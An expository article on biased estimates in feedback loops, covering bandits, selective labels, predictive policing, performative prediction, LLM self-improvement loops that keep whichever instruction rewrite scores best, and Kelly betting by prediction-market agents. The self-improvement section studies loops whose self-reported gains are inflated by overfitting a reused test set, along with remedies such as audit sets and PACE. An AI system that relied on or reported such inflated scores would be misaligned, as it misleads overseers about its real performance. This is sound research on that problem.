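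Denrell and March (2001) had described the same mechanism earlier in management research. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, they called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never sit on one again, hot or cold. They argued that organizations that repeat what has worked become biased against new and risky options, because these are most likely to look worse at first than they are. This can look like risk aversion even if nobody in the organization dislikes risk. Denrell later showed in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the bias can arise when a system merely collects fewer results from options that look bad, without abandoning them.

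These results could easily reassure an operator too much. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, argue that the negative bias applies to an option and a time fixed in advance. Most people look instead at the option with the highest average. In the example above, the higher of the two final averages is too high by 0.35 on average, even though each option's own average is biased downward. The extra try reduced the overstatement but did not reverse it.

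Choosing when to stop testing can also push the average up. Suppose an operator tests an option until its first success and then records the success rate. If the option's true success rate is 10%, the recorded rate will average about 26%, because some tests succeed on the first or second try. Shin and colleagues proved that for one standard algorithm, which stops once it has found a clear leader, the leader's average is too high overall.

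They also derived an identity that explains the low averages. Over many runs, the total of an option's results is, on average, its true value multiplied by its average number of tries. An operator who runs many copies of a loop can therefore get close to an option's true value by dividing its total results by its total number of tries. The bias appears when someone calculates an average for each run and then averages those, because this gives a short, unlucky record the same weight as a long one.

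### Why optimism helps a system that learns

An underestimate can do much more harm than an overestimate of the same size. Suppose a company has a well-tested default worth 0 and tries a new option with noise of 1. It keeps using the new option as long as that option's average result is above 0, and otherwise goes back to the default for good.

If the new option is truly worth −0.5, the company always drops it eventually, after 1.9 tries on average. If it is truly worth 0.5, the company drops it after the first try in 31% of cases and eventually in 47%. Trying the bad option loses the company about one unit in total, whereas dropping the good one forgoes 0.5 in every later cycle, and no later result can reveal that mistake.

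Researchers study such problems as multi-armed bandits, named after slot machines. A player chooses among several machines with unknown payouts and sees only the payout of the one just played. Many bandit algorithms rank options by an upper confidence bound, which is deliberately too high:

upper bound = average result + k × s/√n

Here s is the noise in one result and n is the number of tries. The rule favors options that the system has little data on, whereas a lower confidence bound avoids them. If the rule overrates a poor option, the system tries it, n grows, the average settles, and the bound falls. An underrated good option would not be corrected this way, because the system would have no reason to try it again.

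With k = 2, the company would drop the good option in less than 2% of cases instead of 47%. It would also take longer to give up on the bad one, roughly 15 tries instead of 1.9, and would lose about 6.5 more as a result. Keeping the good option is worth up to 125 over 250 cycles, so the loss from optimism is comparatively small here. Standard versions let k grow slowly with the number of cycles, so that the system never abandons an option permanently.

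In simulations by Nie and colleagues, a rule of this kind also gave more accurate records than a greedy rule, which always takes the option with the highest average so far. The three options were worth 2, 1.5 and 1. The underestimate for the best option soon shrank to almost nothing under the upper-bound rule but remained under the greedy rule, because in some runs the system got stuck on a worse option and never collected the results that would have corrected the estimate.

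Van Hasselt pointed out that this deliberate optimism differs from the overestimation in Q-learning. An optimistic bound falls as the system tries an option more often, but Q-learning still overvalued its roulette bets by many dollars after 100,000 rounds. An upper bound is also a poor forecast, so an operator who ranks options by it needs a separate estimate for the budget.

Optimism has drawbacks that may not appear in a simple example. Denrell and March noted that any protection against rejecting good options too early makes a system persist longer with bad ones. Optimism is a poor policy if a single bad try can ruin the operator. It also requires options that recur, unlike those in the running example.

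### When the system sees results only for the cases it accepts

A lender keeps receiving new applicants, and it learns whether one repays only if it makes the loan. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, since "label" is the usual machine learning term for a recorded outcome. *The Selective Labels Problem* uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if the judge released that person. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) addresses the same gap in company records, which contain no interview results for applicants the company never interviewed. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, notes the connection with bandit problems, where the player also sees only the result of the chosen action.

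Missing outcomes can leave an error in place forever. Suppose a lender approves applicants whose forecast chance of repaying is at least 70%. For one group, the model forecasts 60%, although 85% would repay. The lender rejects them all, so no result ever contradicts the forecast. If the forecasts for the other applicants are correct, the model will look perfectly calibrated in the log. D’Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, identifies missing outcomes as the central difficulty in judging a replacement for human decisions, because the available data come from the system one wants to improve.

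Retraining on such a log can also make a model more extreme. In an example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), the model scores each applicant by multiplying a single feature by a coefficient, and accepts those who score at least zero. With any positive coefficient, it accepts only applicants whose feature equals 1, and all of these succeed. Because their data contain no failures, a larger coefficient fits better, so retraining raises the coefficient to the highest value allowed.

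### Police patrols and the urn

Predictive policing software uses records of past crime to decide where to send patrols, and what those patrols find is added to the records. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), the best-known analysis of such a loop, models this as an urn that contains red balls for area A and black balls for area B. Each day the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends its one officer to the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime, the department adds another ball of the same color. The share of red balls is the system's forecast of A's share of crime.

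When both areas have the same crime rate, the forecast settles at a random value, not necessarily near 50%, that depends on the starting balls and on early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each color, every final share between 0% and 100% is equally likely. If it starts with many balls, the share barely moves from its starting value. Ensign and colleagues used 609 and 379 recorded incidents from two areas of Oakland, California. In an urn with those numbers, the first area would keep about 62% of the patrols indefinitely, even if crime were equally common in both.

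When the rates differ, the area with more crime eventually gets every patrol. In their example, officers discover crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, so patrols end up going only to B. This outcome is certain, but only in the limit of infinitely many visits. Ignoring luck, the ratio of black to red balls grows only as the eleventh root of the growth in black balls. Starting from equal numbers, B's count must become about 86 times as large before B gets 60% of the patrols. For 90%, the factor is 9¹¹, or about 31 billion. With rates this close, the practical problem is that the system hardly corrects its initial split of patrols.

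The drift is faster when the rates differ more and when the system forgets old data. Ensign and colleagues simulated patrols in Oakland using estimated rates of drug use, and gave each ball in the urn a 1% chance of disappearing each day. At those rates of drug use, the first area should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days its share moved towards 100%. Adding crimes reported by residents, which don't depend on where the police are, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

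The log seems to confirm the forecasts throughout, because the system forecasts more crime in B, sends more patrols there, and so records more crime there. The mistake is to count discoveries without dividing by the number of visits. Dividing would give the correct rates, about 10% and 11%.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction with the same effect. If the system sends patrols to one area 90% of the time and to another 10% of the time, it discards 90% of the discoveries made in the first area and 10% of those made in the second. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial system, the corrected forecasts fluctuated around the right share, while the uncorrected ones varied widely between runs. Reweighting the discoveries instead of discarding them would waste less data. Both versions need the system to send patrols to every area now and then, and neither can correct false records. Ensign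 and colleagues assume that officers discover crime in proportion to how much there is, and they warn that the correction may fail otherwise.

### When the forecast changes the outcome

In the urn model, patrols change what the police record but not how much crime there is. In other loops, acting on a forecast changes the result itself, and researchers call such forecasts performative. *Performative Prediction* (2023) distinguishes self-fulfilling forecasts from self-negating ones. A recommendation system that predicts people will watch a video shows it to more people, so more people watch it. A forecast of heavy traffic on one road can send drivers elsewhere and leave that road clear.

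Self-fulfilling forecasts can hide the optimizer's curse. Suppose a company gives its best engineers to the project with the highest forecast chance of success, 80%. The project would have had a 60% chance with an ordinary team, but the best engineers raise it to 80%, so the log shows no overstatement. Yet they might have raised any other project's chance to 80% too, so the log is no evidence that the system ranked the projects correctly.

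*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) shows that, in medicine, the effect can do harm that the usual statistics don't reveal. Suppose half of all patients have some trait, and with treatment 50% of them survive, compared with 80% of the others. A model learns both rates. Doctors then withhold a burdensome treatment from everyone whose forecast is below 60%, and survival among patients with the trait falls to 30%. The forecasts' AUROC, a ranking score, rises from 0.66 to 0.75. The model appears to have improved because its use widened the survival gap between the groups. After retraining, it correctly forecasts 30% survival for patients with the trait.

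The paper also proves that a model that is well calibrated before and after its introduction is useless for decisions. If the same forecasts match the outcomes in both periods, acting on them has not changed the outcomes. Good calibration in a running system is therefore weak evidence that the system helps.

Repeated retraining doesn't always produce a stable forecast. Suppose the true chance of success is 60% when the forecast is 60%, and each point added to the forecast adds half a point to the true chance. A first forecast of 90% produces a success rate of 75%, which becomes the next forecast. The forecasts then fall to 67.5% and 63.8%, and continue toward 60%. If each point adds 1.5 points instead, a forecast of 62% leads to 63%, then 64.5%, and eventually 100%, while a forecast of 58% falls to zero. If each point subtracts 1.5 points, the forecasts alternate above and below 60%, moving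 further from it each time.

Perdomo and colleagues analyzed this kind of retraining in 2020 and gave conditions under which it converges to a stable point, where the forecasts match the outcomes they bring about. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) objects that such an analysis doesn't cover cases where forecasts strongly affect the data. It also describes a more general result by Farina and Perdomo. If a system learns gradually with one of many standard methods, a random pick from all the versions it has used is close to stable, however the forecasts affect the data. Getting close can take a very large number of versions, and the operator has to deploy each one.

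The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that economic forecasts would inevitably defeat themselves because people would react to them. *Performative Prediction* describes the later answer that a correct forecast exists as long as the outcome changes continuously with the forecast. For a single probability, the graph of the true chance against the forecast, both from 0% to 100%, is an unbroken curve from the left edge of a square to the right edge. The curve must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the true chance.

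In a loop with a threshold, a small change in the forecast can cause a large jump in the chance of the event. Suppose that the chance of a jam on a road is 70%, but drivers avoid the road if the forecast chance is at least 50%, which lowers the actual chance to 30%. No single forecast is then correct. If a system alternates between forecasts of 49% and 51%, jams occur half the time, so its forecasts are almost right on average even though each is wrong by about 20 points.

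More generally, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that a system can always learn to make accurate forecasts of this kind, whatever effect they have, and that such forecasts are often undesirable. In the medical example, a forecast of 80% survival for every patient could also have been close to correct if it had led doctors to find a better treatment, but someone who checked only accuracy would have no reason to prefer it to the forecast of 30%.

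Results from the cases the system acted on don't show whether a forecast was good or came true because of the action. The company with the engineers could take the projects with forecasts near 80%, assign its best engineers to a random half, and compare the success rates of the two halves. If 80% of the assisted projects succeed and 60% of the others do, the forecasts were 20 points too high for ordinary teams, and the engineers made up the difference. This test requires withholding help from some promising projects, which managers will find hard to accept while the log shows forecasts that match the outcomes.

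## Systems that keep whichever change to themselves scores best

Some language-model systems improve themselves by editing the instructions they run on. The system writes a few new versions of its instructions, scores each on a small set of test questions, and keeps the best one if it beats the current version. Then it repeats the process. Other systems do the same with their memories, tools or program code. Hu and Tang (2026) study this "keep-if-better" step in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*.

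This is a forecast-and-act loop in which the test score serves as the forecast. Unlike in the running example, the noise is usually the same in every cycle, because the system keeps reusing the same test questions, called its selection set. The version currently in use is called the incumbent.

In Hu and Tang's main experiments, a Qwen model with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters answers questions and rewrites its own instruction. The instruction starts as a single sentence, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 generations, the model receives the current instruction and four questions it got wrong, then writes four new versions of the instruction. The three tasks are sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measure accuracy separately on another 600 questions that the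 loop never uses.

### Why a reused test set produces false progress

Suppose a rewrite is as accurate as the incumbent, but on 20% of questions only one of them is right. On a random set of 16 questions, the rewrite scores higher 39% of the time. A run of 20 generations makes 80 such comparisons and doesn't correct for making so many. *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) compares this to a researcher who tests many hypotheses on one dataset and keeps whichever reach significance.

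A larger set of questions reduces the noise, but slowly. If two equally good instructions disagree on 20% of questions, the measured difference between them has a standard deviation of about 11 points with 16 questions and 2.8 points with 256.

Reusing the same questions creates a further problem, because they have already influenced the instruction that each rewrite starts from. Suppose every possible instruction gets 50% of all questions right. If a system scored 80 unrelated instructions on 16 questions, the best would score 79% on average. Now suppose that each rewrite starts from the current instruction and reverses the result on one of the 16 questions, picked at random, and on the same share of all other questions. The system keeps the rewrites that fix one of the 16 and rejects those that break one. After 80 rewrites, the current instruction scores almost 100% on the 16 questions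 and still 50% on everything else. Real edits change many answers at once, so real systems rarely overfit this much.

Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, in which earlier results from a dataset determine what someone tests on it next. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork et al., 2015) proposes a safeguard that a keep-if-better loop lacks. The analyst can do anything with the training data but can check results on the held-out data only through an algorithm called Thresholdout. Its guarantees come from differential privacy, a technique that limits how much any answer reveals about individual records, so the analyst can't tailor a result to them.

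### A model of one decision

Hu and Tang split the measured gain of each rewrite into three parts:

measured gain = true gain + shared error + own error

The shared error arises because the system compares all four rewrites with the same incumbent on the same questions. If the incumbent happens to do badly on those questions, all four rewrites look better than they are. This doesn't change their ranking, and the error averages zero when the selection set is fresh. The average overstatement of the top rewrite therefore follows the earlier formula, m × s²/√(τ² + s²), where s is now the standard deviation of the rewrites' individual errors and m is 1.03 for four options.

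That formula applies to the top rewrite whether or not the system accepts it. Accepted rewrites overstate their gains more if most proposals are harmful. Suppose a single rewrite is truly 5 points worse than the incumbent and the total noise has a standard deviation of 5 points. The system, which keeps any rewrite that scores better, accepts it 16% of the time. In those cases, its measured advantage is too high by an average of 7.6 points, so it looks 2.6 points better than the incumbent.

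The best threshold therefore depends on what the system usually proposes. If the errors are independent and true gains have a mean of μ and a standard deviation of τ, the rule with the highest expected improvement in a single generation accepts the top rewrite only if

measured gain > −μ × s²/τ²

Suppose rewrites are 5 points worse on average, their true effects have a standard deviation (τ) of 5 points, and a 16-question test has noise of 10 points. A rewrite should then be kept only if it scores more than 20 points higher than the current version. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 2.5 points and the threshold to 1.25. The keep-if-better rule uses a threshold of zero, which is right only when rewrites make no difference on average.

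In practice, most rewrites were harmful. Hu and Tang scored every rewrite from some of their runs on the 600 held-out questions. On TREC, 75% to 100% of the first rewrites of the one-sentence instruction improved it. But after the first generation, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the instruction they were meant to replace, depending on the model and task, and the average effect ranged from −0.2 to −13.5 points. Using a larger model to write the rewrites changed these figures little.

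The model fully describes only first-generation decisions, because the selection set is still fresh then. For changes accepted in that generation, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 questions, 3.2 with 64 and 0.1 with 256, compared with the model's 9.0, 3.8 and 1.3. The model was less accurate for individual tasks. On Banking77 with 16 questions, for example, the overstatement was 12.9 points but the model gave 7.0, although that comparison rests on only four accepted changes. Hu and Tang also designed this check after seeing the runs.

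### The pre-registered runs

Hu and Tang's early experiments had only three runs per condition, and the loop took its examples of mistakes from the selection set, so a larger set also gave the model more varied feedback. For the main study, they made eight runs per condition, took the examples from a separate pool of 256 questions, and used new held-out questions. They recorded five hypotheses in a dated plan before the first run. They disclose that they wrote the analysis script ten minutes after launch, when 16 of the 336 runs had finished.

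The table shows the results for keep-if-better loops, in percentage points. The real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy over the starting instruction. The gap is the final instruction's score on the selection set minus its held-out accuracy.

| Model and task | Real gain, 16 questions | Real gain, 256 questions | Gap, 16 questions | Gap, 256 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, TREC | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
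| 7B, TREC | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| 1.5B, Banking77 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The prediction about the gap had the most support. The gap was 13 to 20 points with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points with 256. The reduction was statistically significant in three of the four settings and narrowly missed significance on Banking77 (p = 0.058).

The other four hypotheses failed at least in part. Hu and Tang expected larger selection sets to produce larger real gains, which happened on TREC but not on GSM8K. They also expected loops with 16 questions to make the model worse on Banking77, as they had in the early experiments. Four of the eight runs lost accuracy, but the average loss of 0.6 points was no larger than its standard error. The selection scores in those runs rose by 12.5 points.

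The last two hypotheses concerned stricter acceptance rules. One rule used earlier pilot runs to estimate the typical effects of rewrites and accepted a change only if its expected true gain was positive. With 16 questions, it ended 2.1 points below keep-if-better on average (95% interval −4.3 to 0.1), so a real benefit is unlikely. The other rule, select-then-confirm, picked the best rewrite on half of the selection set and accepted it only if it also beat the incumbent on the other half. It ended 1.6 points below keep-if-better, with a standard error of 1.2. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level did much worse on TREC, ending 7.4 points below keep-if-better for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger. It accepted only three changes in 16 runs.

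Much of the real gain on TREC came from replacing a very poor starting instruction, so Hu and Tang also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from a competent one. Each condition had four planned runs. With 16 questions, the loops reported gains of 12.5 points on TREC and 14.1 on Banking77, but held-out accuracy fell by 2.2 points on TREC and did not change on Banking77. With 256 questions, the reported gains were 5.4 points on TREC and 3.3 on Banking77, and the held-out gains were 4.3 and 1.8.

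### Lock-in

An incumbent that scored well by luck is harder for later rewrites to beat. Suppose the incumbent scores 13 points above its true accuracy on the selection set. A rewrite that is truly 5 points better, but scores at its true accuracy, comes in 8 points lower, so the system rejects it. Hu and Tang call this possible mechanism lock-in. It is weaker if rewrites share the incumbent's luck, as they may when they keep most of its wording and get the same questions right.

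The runs are consistent with lock-in. When the same 16 questions had already selected the incumbent, the measured gains of accepted changes were too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points the model predicts for a fresh set of questions. The incumbent's luck counting against its challengers would explain the smaller error, but Hu and Tang didn't isolate the cause.

It is less clear whether lock-in prevents real improvements. In generations 11 to 20 of the runs that scored every rewrite, only 2.3% of rewrites improved held-out accuracy by more than 1.8 points, so the loop had few clear improvements to miss. Another 14% gained between 0 and 1.8 points, too little to distinguish from zero with 600 questions.

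Drawing new selection questions in every generation avoids lock-in, but it reduced the real gain in the one setting where Hu and Tang tried it. On TREC with 64 questions, three runs with fresh questions accepted 33 changes and had an average real gain of 14.4 points, while three runs that reused the same questions accepted 16 changes and averaged 21.3 points. This is probably because most proposals were harmful, so keeping a current version whose score was high by luck blocked more bad changes than good ones. The evidence is weak because there were only three runs of each kind, and the fresh-question runs had fewer valid rewrites per generation. Still, reusing questions can both inflate the reported score and protect the system from harmful changes.

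### GEPA and MIPROv2

GEPA and MIPROv2 are published programs that optimize instructions for language models. GEPA prompts a model to review mistakes made on small batches of training questions and write better instructions. It collects these in a pool and returns the one with the highest score on a validation set that it reuses throughout. MIPROv2 generates a fixed list of instructions at the start, then uses the scores so far to choose which to test next.

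Hu and Tang ran both with Qwen3.5-4B answering the questions and Qwen3.8-27B writing the instructions. The table shows average gains over the starting instruction in five runs. The GEPA figures are for a budget of 2,250 scored answers.

| Program and task | Validation questions | Reported gain | Real gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 16 | 45.0 | 18.5 |
| GEPA, TREC | 256 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 16 | 22.5 | 3.7 |
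| GEPA, Banking77 | 256 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 16 | 11.2 | 5.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 256 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 16 | 5.0 | −1.6 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 256 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

With 16 questions, GEPA's validation score overstated the gain by 26.5 points on TREC and 18.8 on Banking77. When GEPA started from one of its own best programs, it reported a gain of 25 points on each task, but the real gains were 1.6 points on TREC and 4.1 on Banking77. These figures don't cast doubt on the accuracy reported in the original GEPA paper, because it was measured on separate test sets.

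A larger validation set made GEPA's reported scores more accurate but did not clearly improve its results. Because the budget was fixed, checking each candidate on 256 questions left GEPA much less of it for search. Its pool held 9 programs with 256 questions, compared with 91 when it used 16. MIPROv2 searched almost the same list of instructions in both cases, and the larger set nearly doubled its real gain on TREC.

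### Evidence from other research groups

A system's score can change between tests even when the system doesn't. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested the same untrained model twice on 200 math problems, using the setting that should always give the most likely answer. In the second test, the model solved 6 problems it had failed and failed 9 it had solved, a net loss of 3. If the tests had been run in the opposite order, it would have seemed to gain 3. Most such changes came from the way servers process many requests together. In a direct comparison, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of results that changed from 16 to 4.

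Xu and colleagues also found that a correction can be fitted to noise. They counted a problem as newly solvable if the model had failed it in all 128 earlier attempts and then solved it at least once in 128 new ones. When they retested the untrained model, 7 of 25 problems met this rule. Each of the seven had been solved only once, so requiring two successes seemed to remove the false gains. But across 110 comparisons of the untrained model with itself, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of problems as gains.

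The study mainly covers training that changes a model's weights, so it isn't a direct test of loops that edit instructions. It does show that a gain in average accuracy can hide losses on individual problems. After training on its own correct solutions, one model was 5.6 points more accurate on average but had lost 106 of 1,163 problems. An untrained model retested the same number of times typically lost 8.

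Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, measured a much smaller effect. They tuned instructions for eleven models on math and law questions, using two search methods, then scored a shortlist of candidates on separate questions. The top score exceeded a reference value by 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, depending on the subject and search method.

This probably exaggerates the overstatement, because the reference is a weighted average over the shortlist, not the winner's true accuracy, and the weights hardly favor better candidates. Two candidates with scores of 40% and 30% would get weights of 52% and 48%. The winner can therefore exceed the reference partly because it is better, and Zhang and colleagues note that the different reporting rules contribute to the gap. They also picked the winner on half of the questions and scored it on the other half, averaging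 over ten splits. The top score exceeds that average by only 0.7 to 0.9 points in all four combinations. The final questions played no part in the search here, so the difference from Hu and Tang's results is plausible.

### PACE, an acceptance test based on betting

ZayxShawn's remedy, PACE, accepts a change only when there is strong evidence that it helps. PACE scores the current and changed versions of the system on the same questions and ignores those that both get right or both get wrong. Each remaining question counts as a win for the version that got it right. If the two versions are equally good, each is equally likely to win.

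PACE then treats the comparison as a series of bets on the candidate. It starts with a wealth of 1 and bets half its current wealth on each untied question. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate once the wealth reaches 20. Seven straight wins bring the wealth to only 17.1, so the candidate needs an eighth, which brings it to 25.6. If the candidate loses once along the way, it needs ten wins.

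If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, these bets are fair at best, because the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1. The average wealth therefore never rises above its starting value, however long the betting continues. Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false acceptances:

P(wealth ever reaches 20) ≤ 1/20

To see why, suppose there are many useless candidates, each with its own series of bets that stops if the wealth reaches 20. If more than 5% of them reached 20, the average wealth would exceed 0.05 × 20 = 1, but fair bets keep the average at or below 1. Because the 5% limit covers the whole series, PACE can check the wealth after every question and stop at any point. A running measure of evidence with this property is called an e-process, and it can also be used to halt a loop.

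ZayxShawn compared PACE with keep-if-better on small Qwen2.5 models solving math problems, using 40 selection questions. In one test, the starting instruction contained a harmful sentence, and the system could make a large gain by removing it. In the other, no large gain was available, and the model's answers were partly random, as they often are in real use. In the table, an accepted change is useless if accuracy on 120 fresh questions didn't rise.

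| Test and model | Changes per run, keep-if-better (useless) | Accuracy change, keep-if-better | Changes per run, PACE | Accuracy change, PACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large gain available, 1.5B | 3.4 (42%) | +57 | 1.0 | +57 |
| Large gain available, 3B | 3.0 (30%) | +54 | 1.0 | +74 |
| No large gain, 0.5B | 20.7 (82%) | −5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| No large gain, 1.5B | 15.3 (72%) | −3 | 0.3 | −1 |
| No large gain, 3B | 13.3 (100%) | 0 | 0.0 | 0 |

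PACE found the one large improvement and accepted almost nothing else. The differences in accuracy are less certain than the differences in the number of changes accepted, because each condition had only three to five runs. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did about as well, so most of the benefit came from requiring statistical evidence before accepting a change. In the first experiment, stopping early let PACE use about 18% fewer evaluations than keep-if-better.

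PACE can also reject real improvements. When ZayxShawn made the harmful sentence milder, so that removing it gained only 18 points, PACE achieved 14 of them. Smaller gains are much harder to detect. Suppose the candidate and the incumbent differ on 20% of questions and the candidate wins 55% of those, which makes it 2 points better. With a fixed bet of one half, PACE accepts this candidate at most 16% of the time, however large the selection set, because the losses shrink the wealth faster than the slightly more frequent wins rebuild it. A smaller bet would let the wealth grow, but PACE would then need more questions to detect a large improvement.

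The 5% limit applies to each candidate separately, so if a run tests 80 useless candidates, the guarantee allows up to four false acceptances. The guarantee also assumes that the test questions played no part in choosing the candidate. Hu and Tang point out that picking the best of several rewrites before testing it, or reusing the questions in later generations, breaks this assumption. ZayxShawn tests one proposal per round, which avoids the first problem, and relies on experiments instead of a theorem for the second.

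### Acceptance tests over whole runs

None of Hu and Tang's pre-registered runs used PACE, so their finding that stricter rules didn't improve whole runs doesn't necessarily contradict these results. They tested the published version of PACE only on single decisions, by replaying recorded rewrites with fresh selection questions. Some of their early experiments used an e-process for whole runs, but it adjusted its bets to the results so far, and each setting had only three runs.

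In the replay with 16 questions, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The average PACE decision raised it by only 0.02 points, because PACE almost never accepted a change. If two instructions score differently on 20% of questions, a set of 16 contains only about three such questions, and PACE needs at least eight to accept a change. With 128 questions, the average decision raised accuracy by 0.50 points under keep-if-better and 0.43 points under PACE.

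The adjusted e-process had mixed results in full runs. On Banking77, it rejected every change and so avoided the losses that keep-if-better had in the early experiments with the 1.5B model. On TREC with 16 questions, it also rejected every change, and so missed the 15.8 points that keep-if-better gained with the 1.5B model. With 64 questions, it gained 16.0 points with the 1.5B model, close to the 17.8 for keep-if-better, but with the 7B model it gained only 5.9, compared with 15.4 for keep-if-better.

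The two papers' results probably differ mainly because their tests offered different sizes of improvement. ZayxShawn's tests contained either one very large improvement or hardly any, and a strict rule does well in both cases. On TREC, the Qwen2.5 loops improved in several moderate steps, which a strict rule can easily miss on a small set. Lock-in may also explain why rules that helped in single decisions didn't help over whole runs. After a few generations, an incumbent with a luckily high score already makes keep-if-better strict, so adding a threshold stops fewer bad changes.

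### A separate audit set

An operator can measure a loop's progress accurately without changing how it accepts edits. Hu and Tang propose an audit set, made up of questions that the loop never uses for selection. They scored the starting instruction and the one in place after 19 generations on 64 such questions, and estimated the gain as the difference. This takes 128 evaluations, a tenth of the 1,280 that a loop with 16 selection questions uses to score its rewrites.

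The table compares this estimate of the gain with two others. One is the loop's own report, and the other shrinks each accepted gain using the loop's estimate of how much of the variation between rewrites is noise. The figures are root-mean-square errors in points, which measure how far off a single estimate typically is.

| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 selection questions | 256 selection questions |
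|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Loop's report after shrinkage | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 64-question audit | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

With 16 selection questions, the loop's own report was too high by 10.8 points on average. Shrinkage removed nearly all of this error, but it corrected too much on TREC and too little on the other two tasks. It can't remove the luck that the incumbent accumulates on a reused set, because that luck affects the scores of all rewrites. The audit's errors averaged zero on every task, and it reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points.

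An error of 5.7 points is still nearly as large as the average true gain of 6.2 points in these runs. With 256 selection questions, the loop's own report was typically closer to the truth than the audit, but was still 1.8 points too high on average. The audit's remaining error comes from its small size. If the starting and final instructions differ on 20% of questions, reducing the error to 2 points takes about 500 audit questions. As with any held-out data, the operator also has to keep the audit results out of later choices, including the choice between several runs of the loop.

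## Agents that bet on their largest apparent edge

A program that trades on a prediction market often looks for the contracts with the largest edge, or gap between its own probability and the price. The price is also a forecast, made by people with money at stake. When the two forecasts differ widely, the program may be using information that the other traders don't have, or its probability may be wrong. Selecting the contracts with the widest gaps will therefore select many where the program's probability is wrong.

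### How much of an edge is real

Suppose the program's probability and the market price both equal the true chance plus an error. The true chance cancels out of the difference:

edge = program's error − price's error

The program profits only from the price's error. If the two errors are independent, normal and average zero, with standard deviations s for the program and m for the price, then

average real edge = stated edge × m² / (s² + m²)

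If the program's error, s, is 10 points and the market's error, m, is 5, only a fifth of any edge is real. The largest of ten such edges averages 17 points, of which about 3.4 are real. If the figures are swapped, so that the program is more accurate than the market, four fifths of each edge is real. Errors that the program and the market share cancel out, so they don't affect the edge.

Under this formula, a larger edge is still a better bet. That can change if the program sometimes makes a large mistake, such as misreading the rules that decide when a contract pays. Suppose both errors usually have a standard deviation of 5 points, but the program's error has a standard deviation of 40 in one forecast out of twenty.

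| Stated edge (points) | Average real edge (points) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 4.9 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 30 | 0.7 |
| 40 | 0.6 |

Edges of 30 points or more are almost always gross mistakes, so the program would do better to skip them or have someone check them than to rank them first.

Wang and colleagues reproduce Raven-Agent's reasoning behind one very large edge. In March 2026, traders gave oil a 65.4% chance of settling at $100 or more by the end of the month. Raven-Agent started from that figure and subtracted 20 points because only official settlement prices counted, 17 because the notes on the market's page mentioned oil only above "70+", and 10 because little time was left. That left 18%, and an edge of 47 points on the contract that paid if oil stayed below $100. The forecast may have been right, but other traders could see the same facts, so the price probably already reflected them and Raven-Agent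 counted them twice.

For a program's apparent edges to be real, its probabilities must be calibrated and must also stay right on average once the price is known. This is the earlier condition for surviving selection, applied to a ranking that uses the price. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) assumes it in a proof about the returns of a calibrated forecaster. If it held, every positive edge would be profitable on average before costs. The assumption is strong because it means the price adds no information about the outcome beyond the program's forecast.

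### The Kelly stake

An agent also has to decide how much to bet. The usual answer is the Kelly criterion, published in 1956, which maximizes the long-run growth rate of wealth. Suppose a contract costs q, pays one dollar with probability p, and the agent stakes a share f of its wealth. A win multiplies its wealth by 1 − f + f/q, and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many such bets, the logarithm of wealth grows at an average rate of

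g = p × log(1 − f + f/q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − f)

The best stake is where the slope of g is zero:

p(1 − q) / (q + f(1 − q)) = (1 − p) / (1 − f)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in f leaves

f = (p − q) / (1 − q)

The stake, as a fraction of the agent's wealth, is the edge divided by the most the contract can gain. With a 10-point edge, the stake is half of the agent's wealth at a price of 0.80, but only 11% at a price of 0.10.

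The formula is right only if p is the true chance. Suppose the price is 0.50 and the agent forecasts 0.70, so the full Kelly stake is 0.20/0.50, or 40% of wealth. If the true chance is 0.55, the bet is still favorable, but the growth rate is

0.55 × log(1.4) + 0.45 × log(0.6) = −0.045

which shrinks wealth by about 4.4% per bet. A quarter of that stake grows wealth by about 0.5%. After 100 bets, a typical agent with the full stake has about 1% of its money left, while one with the quarter stake has 65% more than it started with. Average wealth under the full stake actually rises by 4% per bet, because a few very lucky runs end with enormous gains.

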